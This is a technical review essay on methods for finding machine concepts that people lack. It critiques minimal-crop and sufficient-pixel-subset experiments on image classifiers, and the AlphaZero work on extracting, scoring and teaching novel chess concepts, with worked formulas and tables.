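### Why the selection decides the result

Suppose people recognise an eagle whenever a crop includes the beak, and a network recognises it whenever a crop includes enough feathers. A search guided by people's answers stops at a crop that only just includes the beak. The next cut removes the beak, so people fail, but the network's answer hardly changes because the feathers remain. A search guided by the network stops at a crop with just enough feathers, and the next cut makes the network fail but hardly affects people's answers. People and the network each have a large recognition gap on their own crops and a small one on the other's, even if both are equally sensitive to a missing detail.

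A minimal crop marks the limit of one observer's ability, so testing a second observer on it only shows whether their limits coincide. Funke and colleagues therefore concluded that people and networks both have sharp drops in recognition but differ in the precise features they need. They also reversed the 2016 argument. If low machine performance on human-selected crops proved that machines lack something critical, low human performance on machine-selected crops would prove the same about people. Funke and colleagues considered that conclusion an obvious overreach.

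Their own figure of 0.99 also has limits, since it comes from only three of the ten photographs. One photograph matched no ImageNet class, and the network was less than 50% confident about six others before any cropping, so those six had no minimal crop. The 0.99 is also a difference in one network's confidence, while the 0.71 is a difference in the share of people who answered correctly. Networks tend to put nearly all their confidence in one class, so when confidence drops below 0.5, it often falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The result shows that the network's confidence drops sharply, but not that it drops more steeply than human accuracy.

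None of these gaps is a novelty score, because a gap compares two crops for one observer. Someone who is looking for concepts that people lack would need to compare two observers on one crop:

$$D(c) = p_{\text{network}}(c) - p_{\text{people}}(c)$$

If a network identifies 90% of one kind of crop and people identify 30%, $D$ is 0.6. The reference set here is whatever the tested people can recognise in a crop.

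The same selection effect can bias this score. A researcher who picks the crops with the highest network confidence and the lowest human accuracy will include some that the network got right by chance and some that people got wrong by chance. To correct for this, the researcher could choose the crops with one network and one group of people, then compute $D$ with another network and another group. The researcher could also drop any crop that the network stops recognising when the frame moves by a pixel, since a concept that people could use should survive such a change.

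### How to find a sufficient input subset

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) dropped the requirement that the surviving pixels form a rectangle. Their unit is the sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that is enough by itself to keep a network confident:

$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside the set $S$ masked, $f_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. Masking a pixel means replacing it with the average value over all images, which should give the network as little information as possible.

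Backward selection finds the sufficient subset by removing the least useful pixels first. For example, a network might classify an image of four pixels, A to D, with 99% confidence, where the threshold is 90%. The algorithm masks each pixel in turn and measures the remaining confidence, which is 98% without A, 95% without B, 70% without C and 60% without D. It therefore masks A permanently and tests the other three again. Removing B now leaves 93%, more than removing C or D would, so it masks B next. If removing either C or D would then lower the confidence below 90%, those two pixels are the sufficient subset.

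Ranking an image's pixels takes many runs of the network. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels. The algorithm needs about 525,000 runs to rank all 1,024 pixels. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it would need about 1.26 billion.

Carter and colleagues developed Batched Gradient SIS to handle larger images. It represents the mask as a list $M$, with 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a masked one, and calculates

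$$\nabla_M f_c\big(x \odot (1-M)\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each pixel is multiplied by its own entry in $1-M$. The gradient estimates, for all pixels at once, how the network's confidence would change if each were masked a little more. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient with the current mask.
2. Mask the $k$ visible pixels whose removal should reduce confidence least.
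3. Repeat until no pixels are left, keeping a record of the order.
4. Take the pixels that lasted longest, as many as the network needs to reach the threshold.

With $k$ = 100, the larger photograph requires about 500 gradient calculations. However, a gradient only predicts the effect of a small change to one pixel, while the algorithm masks a hundred pixels completely. The result may therefore contain more pixels than the slower method would have kept, though it always reaches the threshold because the researchers check it with the network.

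### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

On CIFAR-10 photographs that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient subset covered less than 5% of the image. In another comparison, Carter and colleagues kept exactly 5% of every image, or about 51 pixels, and masked the rest. The table gives the percentage of test images that each of three kinds of network classified correctly.

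| Network and training | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, trained on full images | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 |
| ResNet18, trained on full images | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 |
| VGG16, trained on full images | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 |
| ResNet20, trained on the same kind of subset | – | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18, trained on the same kind of subset | – | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16, trained on the same kind of subset | – | 92.6 | 53.7 |

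Four people tried to classify 100 of these images from the same selected pixels. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people who see the full images. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Carter and colleagues suggest that people did better than this because of colour, since a patch of blue makes an aeroplane, ship or bird more likely. Human accuracy rose steadily as more pixels became visible.

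This is close to a measurement of $D$, and the difference is large, at about 75 percentage points. But the top half of the table is less surprising than it looks, because backward selection keeps the pixels that preserve the network's original answer. The same network will therefore nearly always repeat that answer. Selecting pixels that preserve each person's answer might raise human accuracy too.

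The bottom half is meant to answer this objection. New networks trained on the selected pixels of the training images did almost as well on the selected pixels of unseen test images. This also worked when one type of network chose the pixels and another type learned from them. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical signals that hold across the collection.

Another possible explanation is that the choice of pixels reveals the class. Before anyone masks a test image, the first network has processed all of it and assigned it a class. If that network tended to keep pixels near the top of images it classified as aeroplanes and near the bottom of images it classified as ships, a new network could learn to predict the class from the positions alone. Painting all the retained pixels the same colour before training would show how much of the accuracy comes from position.

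A different result counts against treating the subsets as concepts. One ResNet18 was 94.8% accurate on the pixels it selected, but a second ResNet18 trained on the same photographs was only 25.8% accurate on them. A pattern that only one of two such similar networks recognises reliably is more likely to be a quirk of that network than something people have overlooked.

### The border result on ImageNet

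Carter and colleagues applied the batched method to ImageNet photographs with Inception-V3, the classifier that ACE's inventors used. On average, 9% of a photograph's pixels were enough for the network to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photographs, the pixels clustered along the borders, although the objects are usually near the centre.

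The researchers infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but the border pattern depends partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the batched method also favoured the edges, but the slower method produced different maps. One concentration along the bottom edge came entirely from how the slower method broke ties. The researchers reply that every subset is sufficient however they found it. This is true, but a photograph can contain many sufficient subsets, and a method that prefers the edges will report the ones there. To show that the network relies on the border when the pizza is in full view, they would have to change the border without changing the pizza.

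### Crops, scattered pixels and synthetic images

A crop keeps neighbouring pixels together, so it preserves edges, textures and small shapes, almost none of which survive in scattered pixels. Someone who cannot identify a ship from 51 scattered pixels may be unable to see any structure in them, so the failure is weak evidence that they lack a concept. Masking the other pixels also creates sharp contrasts around each retained pixel that were not in the photograph. For both reasons, a crop that people fail to recognise is better evidence of an unfamiliar concept than a set of scattered pixels.

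Both differ from a synthetic feature visualisation, an image that an algorithm produces by adjusting pixels until a chosen neuron or concept vector responds strongly. The algorithm can exploit any weakness in the network, so the result may not resemble any real photograph. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) demonstrates a strong form of this problem with altered photographs. At the strongest setting, the classifier under attack still labelled all of the images correctly, while CLIP, a model trained on a broad range of pictures and captions, correctly labelled only 24% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and 33% of the altered ImageNet images, where chance was 10%. A pattern in a synthetic image may exist only in that image, whereas a pattern in a real crop occurred in at least one photograph with a known label, and researchers can count how often it occurs in others.

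One side effect of cropping is a change in scale. Researchers usually enlarge a crop to fit the network's input, which makes fine textures coarser. Srivastava and colleagues checked crops of 224 pixels a side, which need no enlargement, and found the same fragility. Enlargement therefore can't be the cause for crops of that size, but it could still matter for small crops, which need far more of it.

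The edge of a crop can also cut through a shape and create a new one. Srivastava and colleagues tested this indirectly with a small network. When they moved a 12-pixel image around on a black background, 75% of one-pixel moves changed the network's answer. Altering the network so that position mattered less reduced this to 10%. But when they moved a crop's frame across a photograph instead, about 65% of crops of that size remained fragile even in the altered network. Moving the frame adds a line of pixels on one side and removes one on the other, which was apparently enough to change the answer.

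Cropping removes context, but giving people a list of possible answers may restore some of it. A person choosing from ten classes can rule out most objects before looking at the crop. A fair comparison would give people the same list of classes and the same amount of practice with crops as the network.

### A real regularity or an accident of the dataset

When a network consistently recognises a kind of crop that people do not, it may be using a regularity in the world that nobody has noticed, or an accident of how the photographs were collected. High accuracy on test images does not show which, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and share its accidents.

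Carter and colleagues mention a classifier for skin cancer that relied on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists include a ruler when they already suspect cancer, so the cue is predictive but reveals nothing about the disease. The bamboo around a panda is a less clear case, because pandas live among bamboo, but a network that depends on it may fail to recognise a panda in a concrete enclosure.

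They call this behaviour overinterpretation, a name that favours the second reading. They define it as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain no meaningful features, and they use human judgement to decide what is meaningful. A visual concept that people do not have would therefore meet this definition when first discovered. But the researchers have some evidence that the small subsets are harmful. The subsets behind wrong answers were consistently smaller than those behind right ones, even though the networks were less confident when they were wrong and should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold.

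If the cue is an accident of the dataset, it should stop working on photographs that other people took, selected and labelled. Carter and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, where the networks again did as well on the selected 5% of pixels as on the full images. But those images are blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged copies of the original test photographs, so they retain the original accidents of framing and background. Even an independent collection can share an accident if photographers have the same habits, so several sources are better than one.

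**Training people on the crops.** The four participants who saw the 5% images had no examples to learn from. Researchers could show people labelled crops and then test them on new ones, as others have tried to do with networks' cues in mug shots and medical images. People who learn the cue may be able to say what it is, and if it is an artefact such as a ruler, it needs no further investigation. People can learn a quirk of one dataset as easily as a real pattern, so the final test should use photographs from another source. If people fail to learn the cue, the result would be harder to interpret, because the pattern might be real but too faint for people to see.

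**Removing the cue.** In a different experiment, Funke and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline. BagNet-33 reached almost 90% accuracy, although it combines evidence from small patches and cannot follow an outline around the page. It apparently relied on a short line with a loose end, which occurred only in drawings with an open outline because all the distracting lines were long. When the researchers added short distracting lines, BagNet-33 failed. ResNet-50, trained on the same task, still did well, so it could not have depended much on that cue.

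Photographs are harder to edit so cleanly, and a network that loses one sufficient subset may use another. Carter and colleagues tried a cruder method, hiding a random 20% of pixels during both training and testing. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3 percentage points on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set and rose by 5 to 6 points on the damaged copies. We would expect this if the networks had been using fragile cues. But training with missing pixels may simply make a network more robust to noise, which is one of the kinds of damage in the copies.

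### Minimal crops and current models

The still-image experiments used networks that are now old, and newer work has moved to video. *Human vs. Machine Minds* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of progressively cropped first-person clips of people working in kitchens. In a larger comparison, *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026), the same group cropped 36 clips in up to seven rounds and asked 4,360 people recruited online to describe the action in up to three words. Each person saw only one crop from any clip. The model was a video classifier built on a CLIP-style image encoder and trained on 67,179 kitchen clips.

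The human recognition gap was between 31 and 43 percentage points for each of the 14 actions, such as pouring or cutting, while the model's ranged from –2 to 19. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues conclude that people rely on a few critical details, especially the hand and the object it is using, while the model uses surrounding objects and lower-level visual features.

These numbers resemble the 2016 result and are open to the same objection. People's answers alone determined which crops were minimal, so the human gap was bound to be large. The two gaps also measure different things, since the human gap is a difference in the share of correct answers and the model's is a change in confidence. For the action "put", the researchers counted the model as recognising a crop if its confidence was at least about 0.15, and a confidence that low cannot fall by 30 points.

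The most interesting cases for finding new concepts are those in which cropping made the model more confident but stopped people from recognising the action. The model might be using a cue that people overlook, but the crop might also have removed something misleading or left a familiar kitchen object that often accompanies the action. A better way to look for unfamiliar cues would be to guide the search with the model's outputs, then test the results on people.

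No one seems to have run such a search on still images with current vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The search would need a control that older classifiers did not, because a model might name the object in a crop by guessing from the question. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that leading models describe images they were never given and score strikingly high on visual tests without any image.

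*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image. A crop test could do the same and count only the improvement over the no-image answers as recognition. If a model named the right object for 60% of crops and for 45% of the same questions with no image, the crops would have added 15 points. The researcher should not tell the model that the image is missing. Asadi found that scores fell markedly when models were told to guess, so announcing the missing image would lower the baseline and make the crops seem more informative than they are.

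## AlphaZero: scoring chess concepts against human games

The crop experiments compared networks only with the people who took the test. Chess offers a much larger reference set, because players have recorded their games for centuries. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used grandmasters' games to score concepts from AlphaZero, which taught itself chess. A concept scores high if it fits AlphaZero's games better than the grandmasters'.

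### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network takes in a position, its recent history and details such as castling rights, as Schut explains in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the chess study. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from 1 (the player to move wins) to −1 (the opponent wins).

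The policy and the value share 19 blocks of layers, and then the network splits into a branch for each. Layer 19 is the last shared layer, and layer 23 is the first in the policy branch. Both layers have 16,384 neurons, or 256 for each square of the board.

The search builds a tree of positions. From a position $s$, it explores the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

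Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value found by the search after that move, and $P(s,a)$ is the policy's probability for it. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count the visits to the position and to the move, and $C(s)$ controls how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high policy probability and few visits, and it shrinks with each visit to the move. AlphaZero then plays the move with the most visits. The finished tree contains AlphaZero's chosen line of play and many rejected lines.

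### Extracting a concept from a line of play

Schut and colleagues look for concepts that explain a plan, meaning a sequence of moves with a purpose. In one of their examples, White's queen and rook are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. A concept that explains the plan should be more strongly present along AlphaZero's chosen line than along the rejected ones.

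To find such a concept, they solve an optimisation problem. If $z_t^+$ is a layer's activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^-$ is the same for a rejected line, the concept vector $v$ is the solution to

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t$$

Minimising the sum of the entries' absolute values leaves most of them at zero, as in the loss of a sparse autoencoder. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as printed, so a working version needs another requirement, such as a minimum difference between the two lines.

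Suppose a layer has three neurons and the minimum difference is 1. The chosen line gives activations of (3, 1, 4) after one move and (2, 1, 5) after two, while the rejected line gives (2, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 3). The first neuron is more active on the chosen line after one move but on the rejected line after two. Only the third neuron is more active on the chosen line both times, and the solution is (0, 0, 0.5). With this vector, the chosen line scores 2 and 2.5, and the rejected line scores 1 and 1.5.

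In a layer of 16,384 neurons, many vectors can fit a single pair of lines. The researchers therefore add rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line, which reduces the number of vectors that fit by accident. They leave out pairs with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero may have chosen between them almost arbitrarily. For plans that avoid something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

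They checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled, using 80% of the examples to find each vector and the rest to test it. In layer 19, the inequality held in 99% of test cases for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for themes from the Strategic Test Suite (a collection of chess puzzles), and 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. A random direction would satisfy it about half the time. Strengthening a strategic concept in the activations could also help AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme, so at least some of the vectors affect its play.

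### Positions on which two versions disagree

Most positions in AlphaZero's games involve ideas that any good player knows. To find less familiar ones, Schut and colleagues compared the moves of two versions of AlphaZero whose strength differed by 75 Elo points. Elo is the standard rating for chess players, and by its usual formula the stronger version should score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker one, with a draw worth half a point. (The thesis gives 0.68, but that would require a lead of about 130 points.)

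Both versions come from the end of training, when AlphaZero was already stronger than the best human players. If their policies prefer different moves, the stronger version has probably learned something late in training that affects the choice, and concepts learned late are more likely to be beyond human knowledge. Comparing the final version with a beginner would mostly reveal basics, such as not leaving a piece undefended.

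Schut and colleagues report that they generated 1,308 games from a range of catalogued openings, because a trained AlphaZero on given hardware always plays the same game from the same starting position. They kept a position only if the stronger and weaker versions of AlphaZero chose different moves and the difference changed the stronger version's evaluation. They then searched for a concept in each of the 3,974 remaining positions.

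The selection makes novelty more likely but cannot establish it. A network may learn ideas in a different order from people, so one it learns late may already be familiar to them. Later training can also change a move without reflecting any general idea. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position. They also keep only concepts that another network can learn from examples, and then filter by the novelty score.

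### Comparing the ranks

Before scoring individual concepts, Schut and colleagues checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They took 17,184 positions from each kind of game and ran them through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, this produced two tables of activations, with one row per position and one column per neuron.

The rank of a table is the number of independent directions needed to rebuild all its rows. If the rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the rank is 2, because the third row is the sum of the first two. Schut and colleagues treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

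| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than human games, by about 5% in layer 19 and 3% in layer 23, so the researchers searched for new concepts in those layers. A greater variety of positions could also raise the rank, but they argue against this explanation because AlphaZero's games have a slightly lower rank at the input.

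The input rank is a weak measure of variety, though. It depends mainly on which pieces appear on which squares, and much less on how pieces are arranged together, which is what later layers respond to. Two collections of positions could therefore have the same input rank even if one contains many more unusual arrangements.

The gap in layer 19 implies that at least 412 independent directions occur in AlphaZero's sample and not in the human one. But a single odd position can add a direction, so these directions may not correspond to 412 concepts, or even to one. The ranks also don't determine how much the samples overlap. They sum to 16,126, which is less than the number of neurons, so the samples could have no direction in common, or AlphaZero's directions could include all the human ones.

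The comparison would be more informative with a baseline, such as the difference in rank between two samples of grandmasters' games. If that difference were several hundred, the gap between humans and AlphaZero would be unremarkable. The researchers made sure to use more positions than neurons, so the number of positions did not limit the rank, but further positions could still add new directions.

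### The novelty score

To score a concept, Schut and colleagues need a list of directions for each kind of game, ordered by importance. They get it from the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table of activations as a product of three simpler tables:

$$Z = U \Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$$

For example, three positions might produce the activations (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2) in two neurons. The columns of $V$ are then (1, 0), the direction that accounts for most of these activations, and (0, 1), the next direction, at a right angle to the first. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, 5 and 2, which measure how much each direction accounts for. The columns of $U$, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), record how strongly each position contributes to each direction.

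Let $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ be the directions from human games and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ those from AlphaZero's games. The novelty score of a concept vector $v$ is the error left after rebuilding it from the first $k$ human directions, minus the error left after rebuilding it from AlphaZero's first $k$:

$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i h_i \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i a_i \Big\rVert^2$$

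The coefficients $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the amounts of each direction that give the best fit. Since the directions are at right angles and have length one, the best amount of $h_i$ is simply $v \cdot h_i$, and the score reduces to

$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v \cdot a_i)^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v \cdot h_i)^2$$

The score is the part of the vector's squared length that AlphaZero's directions capture, minus the part that the human directions capture. Both terms use the same number of directions, $k$, because using every available direction would favour the set of games with the higher rank.

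Subtracting one error from the other also keeps random vectors from getting high novelty scores. The two errors are equal on average for a random vector, so its expected score is zero.

Schut and colleagues calculate the score for various values of $k$ and accept a concept only if AlphaZero's error is lower for every value. This rule removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter.

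### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and write $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ for the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that the leading directions, in order, are $e_1$ and $e_2$ in human games and $e_3$ and $e_1$ in AlphaZero's games.

| Concept vector | $k$ | Error with human directions | Error with AlphaZero's directions | Novelty score |
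|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 0.36 | 1.00 | −0.64 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

For the first vector at $k = 1$, the human direction $e_1$ accounts for the entry 0.6 and leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's direction $e_3$ accounts for the entry 0.8 and leaves an error of 0.6² = 0.36, so the score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Adding a second direction removes the rest of AlphaZero's error but doesn't reduce the human error, because the vector has no $e_2$ component. The score is positive at both $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, so the rule accepts the concept. It rejects the second vector because the human directions give the smaller error at both values of $k$.

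At $k = 3$, the human list gains $e_3$ and AlphaZero's gains $e_2$, so both span the whole space. Either list can then reconstruct any vector exactly, so every concept scores zero. In layer 19, neither kind of game spans all 16,384 dimensions, but a concept that lies within both spans will still score zero once $k$ is large enough. The rule can therefore only apply to values of $k$ below that point.

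A concept can therefore pass by being more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in human games, although Schut and colleagues write that they select only concepts with information unique to AlphaZero's games. If $e_3$ is the third human direction, human games do contain it, but it accounts for less of their activations than the other two. The vector (0, 0, 1) would still score 1 at both $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, the highest score possible for a vector of length one. The rule also sets no minimum margin, so a tiny advantage is enough if it appears at every $k$ tested.

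### Which singular vectors the formula needs

The published formula rebuilds the concept vector from columns of $U$, which can't be right if the tables are arranged as Schut and colleagues describe. A column of $U$ has one entry per position (17,184 here), while a concept vector in layer 19 has one entry per neuron (16,384), so one can't be subtracted from the other. The columns of $V$ have the right length, and the formulas above use them as the directions.

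The preprint, the journal article and the thesis all use the same notation, which would be correct if the tables had neurons as rows and positions as columns. The researchers may have transposed the tables in their code, so the slip doesn't mean that their scores are wrong. Anyone who repeats the calculation should use directions in the space of neurons.

Doubling the length of a concept vector multiplies its score by four without changing the score's sign. Length therefore doesn't affect a rule that only checks the sign, but a researcher ranking concepts by novelty should first scale the vectors to the same length.

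### Both sets of games pass through the same network

Human play determined which positions were in the human sample, but AlphaZero's network computed the activations. If White could have won a grandmaster's game with a slow regrouping like the queen move to c1, but neither player thought of it, the network may still respond to the opportunity. The concept would then contribute to the human directions even though no human had it, and the score would underestimate its novelty.

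The score can also err the other way, because players know more than their games show. The sample of 17,184 positions equals little more than 200 complete games of 40 moves each, a small part of what professional players have studied. Players also learn from books, private analysis and chess engines, and Schut and colleagues mention that people have studied AlphaZero's own games and worked out patterns by hand.

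### Concepts that come from AlphaZero's games

A more serious problem is that every candidate concept comes from AlphaZero's games and is then scored on how well it fits those games. The extraction method builds each concept's vector from neurons that distinguish AlphaZero's chosen lines from its rejected ones. These neurons are likely to vary a good deal in AlphaZero's games, so the leading directions from those games may capture them better than the leading directions from human games do. Even a familiar concept could therefore pass the filter.

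*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human concepts from the network's activations after training, even though it had trained without human games. The fact that a concept came from self-play is therefore weak evidence that people lack it. In image experiments, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept differed greatly between two photograph collections. If chess vectors depend as much on the source of their examples, the novelty score may partly measure where a vector came from.

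Scoring known human concepts would show how large this effect is. Schut and colleagues already had suitable ones, including the pieces, openings and strategic themes, which they used to validate the extraction method and interpret the new concepts. But they report no novelty scores for the known concepts in the preprint, its appendices or the journal article's account of the score. The scores they plot are for 120 concepts found in layer 19.

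Without this control, the 27.1% figure is hard to interpret. If the rule also accepted 70% of known concepts, it would hardly distinguish new from old, but if it accepted only 5%, the concepts that passed would be much more likely to be new.

The known concepts would have to come from both human games and AlphaZero's. A researcher could extract one vector for a knight outpost, a secure square deep in the opponent's half, from grandmasters' games and another from AlphaZero's. Because the concept is the same, if the first vector failed and the second passed, the score would depend on the source of the examples. It would also help to calculate AlphaZero's directions from games that were not used to extract any of the concepts.

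### Linking new concepts to known ones

A concept that passes the filter is still an unnamed list of numbers. Schut compares it to the Dutch word *gezellig*, which has no English translation but which English speakers can begin to understand through words such as "fun" and "warmth". The researchers built a graph connecting the chess concepts to human-labelled ones to provide similar context.

They assume that related concepts arise in the same positions. For each of AlphaZero's concepts $c$, they measure how strongly it is present in a position $x$ and try to predict this from the strengths of the human concepts:

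$$s_c(x) \approx \sum_k \beta_k\, s_k(x)$$

If the coefficient $\beta_k$ differs from zero at the 5% significance level, they draw an arrow from human concept $k$ to $c$. They then run the regressions in the opposite direction, because one concept may help predict another but not the reverse. The graph includes only human concepts whose vectors satisfied the inequality in more than 90% of test cases.

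One of AlphaZero's concepts seemed to involve improving the placement of one's pieces while exploiting weaknesses in the opponent's position. It was most strongly linked to space (control of territory on the board) and to recapturing material. Gaining space was part of the plan in several of the example positions. These links relate the concept to familiar ones but don't give a definition that a player could use.

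The graph is also dense, with 180,609 of 625,681 possible arrows, or 29%. Since 625,681 is 791 squared, the graph seems to cover 791 concepts, with an average of about 228 outgoing arrows each. At a 5% significance level, chance would produce about 31,000 arrows if every pair were tested and no two concepts were related. A single arrow therefore carries little information, and the researchers discuss only the strongest ones.

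The researchers tested the graph by teaching a weaker network one concept and measuring its progress on others. After allowing for some concepts being easier to learn, they found that the network improved more on concepts linked to the one it was taught than on unlinked ones. They ran this test for two concepts, with five linked and five unlinked concepts for each.

The regressions could also give a second novelty score that uses named human concepts, instead of games, as the reference set. If all the human concepts together predicted 70% of the variation in a new concept's strength, its score would be the remaining 30%. This score would depend on how complete the list of human concepts is. Like other scores based on what is left over, it would also miss new combinations of known concepts.

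### Human concepts across the layers of another chess network

A different approach is to measure where in a network human concepts can be found. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) does this for an 18-layer network with 270 million parameters that, unlike AlphaZero, plays without search. The network plays standard chess at grandmaster level but is closer to an amateur at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns.

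Chess960 shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start of the game, which makes memorised openings useless but leaves the rules and most strategic ideas intact. Lomasov and colleagues collected 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, and had strong players annotate them. They took their standard chess positions from the Strategic Test Suite. They tested whether they could detect each concept in the activations of layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, using sparse concept vectors and two other methods. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the concept vectors, which were the most accurate of the three methods on standard chess.

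| Concept | Standard chess | Standard training, Chess960 test | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

Vectors fitted to standard chess positions scored 4 to 11 percentage points lower on Chess960. The paper's summary gives a fall of 10 to 20%, which is more than most of its figures support. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Some of the loss may instead come from the vectors, which could have picked up features of common openings unrelated to the concept. Vectors fitted only to Chess960 did worse still on three of the six concepts, perhaps because there were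 few examples to fit them to.

Accuracy differed more between layers, generally falling from 70–85% in layers 2 and 5 to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards alien representations, in which the network becomes less human-like as it gets closer to choosing a move.

The results do not show that anything new has replaced the human concepts. A late layer may discard information that the network no longer needs. Once earlier layers have used an open file to evaluate a move, later layers may keep the evaluation but not the information about the file. A layer that represented little except the quality of the chosen move would score poorly on all six concepts, even though few people would call move quality an alien idea.

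AlphaZero doesn't show the same pattern. Schut and colleagues used strategic themes from the same test suite for validation, and the vectors for those themes still satisfied the inequality in 92% of cases in layer 19 and 90% in layer 23, close to the network's output. The two measures are not equivalent, because Schut and colleagues compared lines of play and Lomasov and colleagues classified positions. Still, a network can evidently play at a superhuman level while keeping familiar concepts in its last layers.

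Chess960 might be more useful as a test of the new concepts themselves. Schut and colleagues found them in games that began from catalogued openings, so some of the vectors may depend on the pawn structures and piece placements those openings produce. A researcher could run AlphaZero from shuffled starting positions and check whether each vector still separates chosen lines from rejected ones. AlphaZero would first need some training on the variant, because otherwise a failure could just mean it plays Chess960 badly.

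## AlphaZero: testing whether a new concept can be taught and used

A concept vector can fit AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games and still be useless, so Schut and colleagues also tested whether a learner that lacked a concept could pick it up from examples and apply it to new positions. They first tested weaker chess networks, which let them discard most of the candidate concepts, and then four grandmasters.

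### The teachability score

The examples are prototypes, positions in which a concept is more strongly present along AlphaZero's chosen line of play than along a rejected one. Schut sampled 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games, searched them for each concept's prototypes, and split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.

The teacher is the fully trained AlphaZero. The student has to understand chess but lack the concept, and no network could learn the whole game from a small set of prototypes. Schut and colleagues therefore used checkpoints, which are copies of AlphaZero saved during its training. To estimate how much of a concept a checkpoint already has, they counted how often it prefers the same move as the teacher:

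$$\text{overlap}(\pi_s, \pi_t) = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x_i \in X_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max \pi_s(x_i) = \arg\max \pi_t(x_i)\big]$$

Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the policies of the student and the teacher, and $\arg\max$ picks the most probable move. The bracket equals 1 if the two moves match and 0 otherwise. A checkpoint that picks AlphaZero's move in 9 of 50 test positions has an overlap of 0.18. The student for each concept is the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2.

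The student then trains on the other prototypes by minimising

$$\sum_{x_i \in X_{\text{train}}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x_i), \pi_s(x_i)\big)$$

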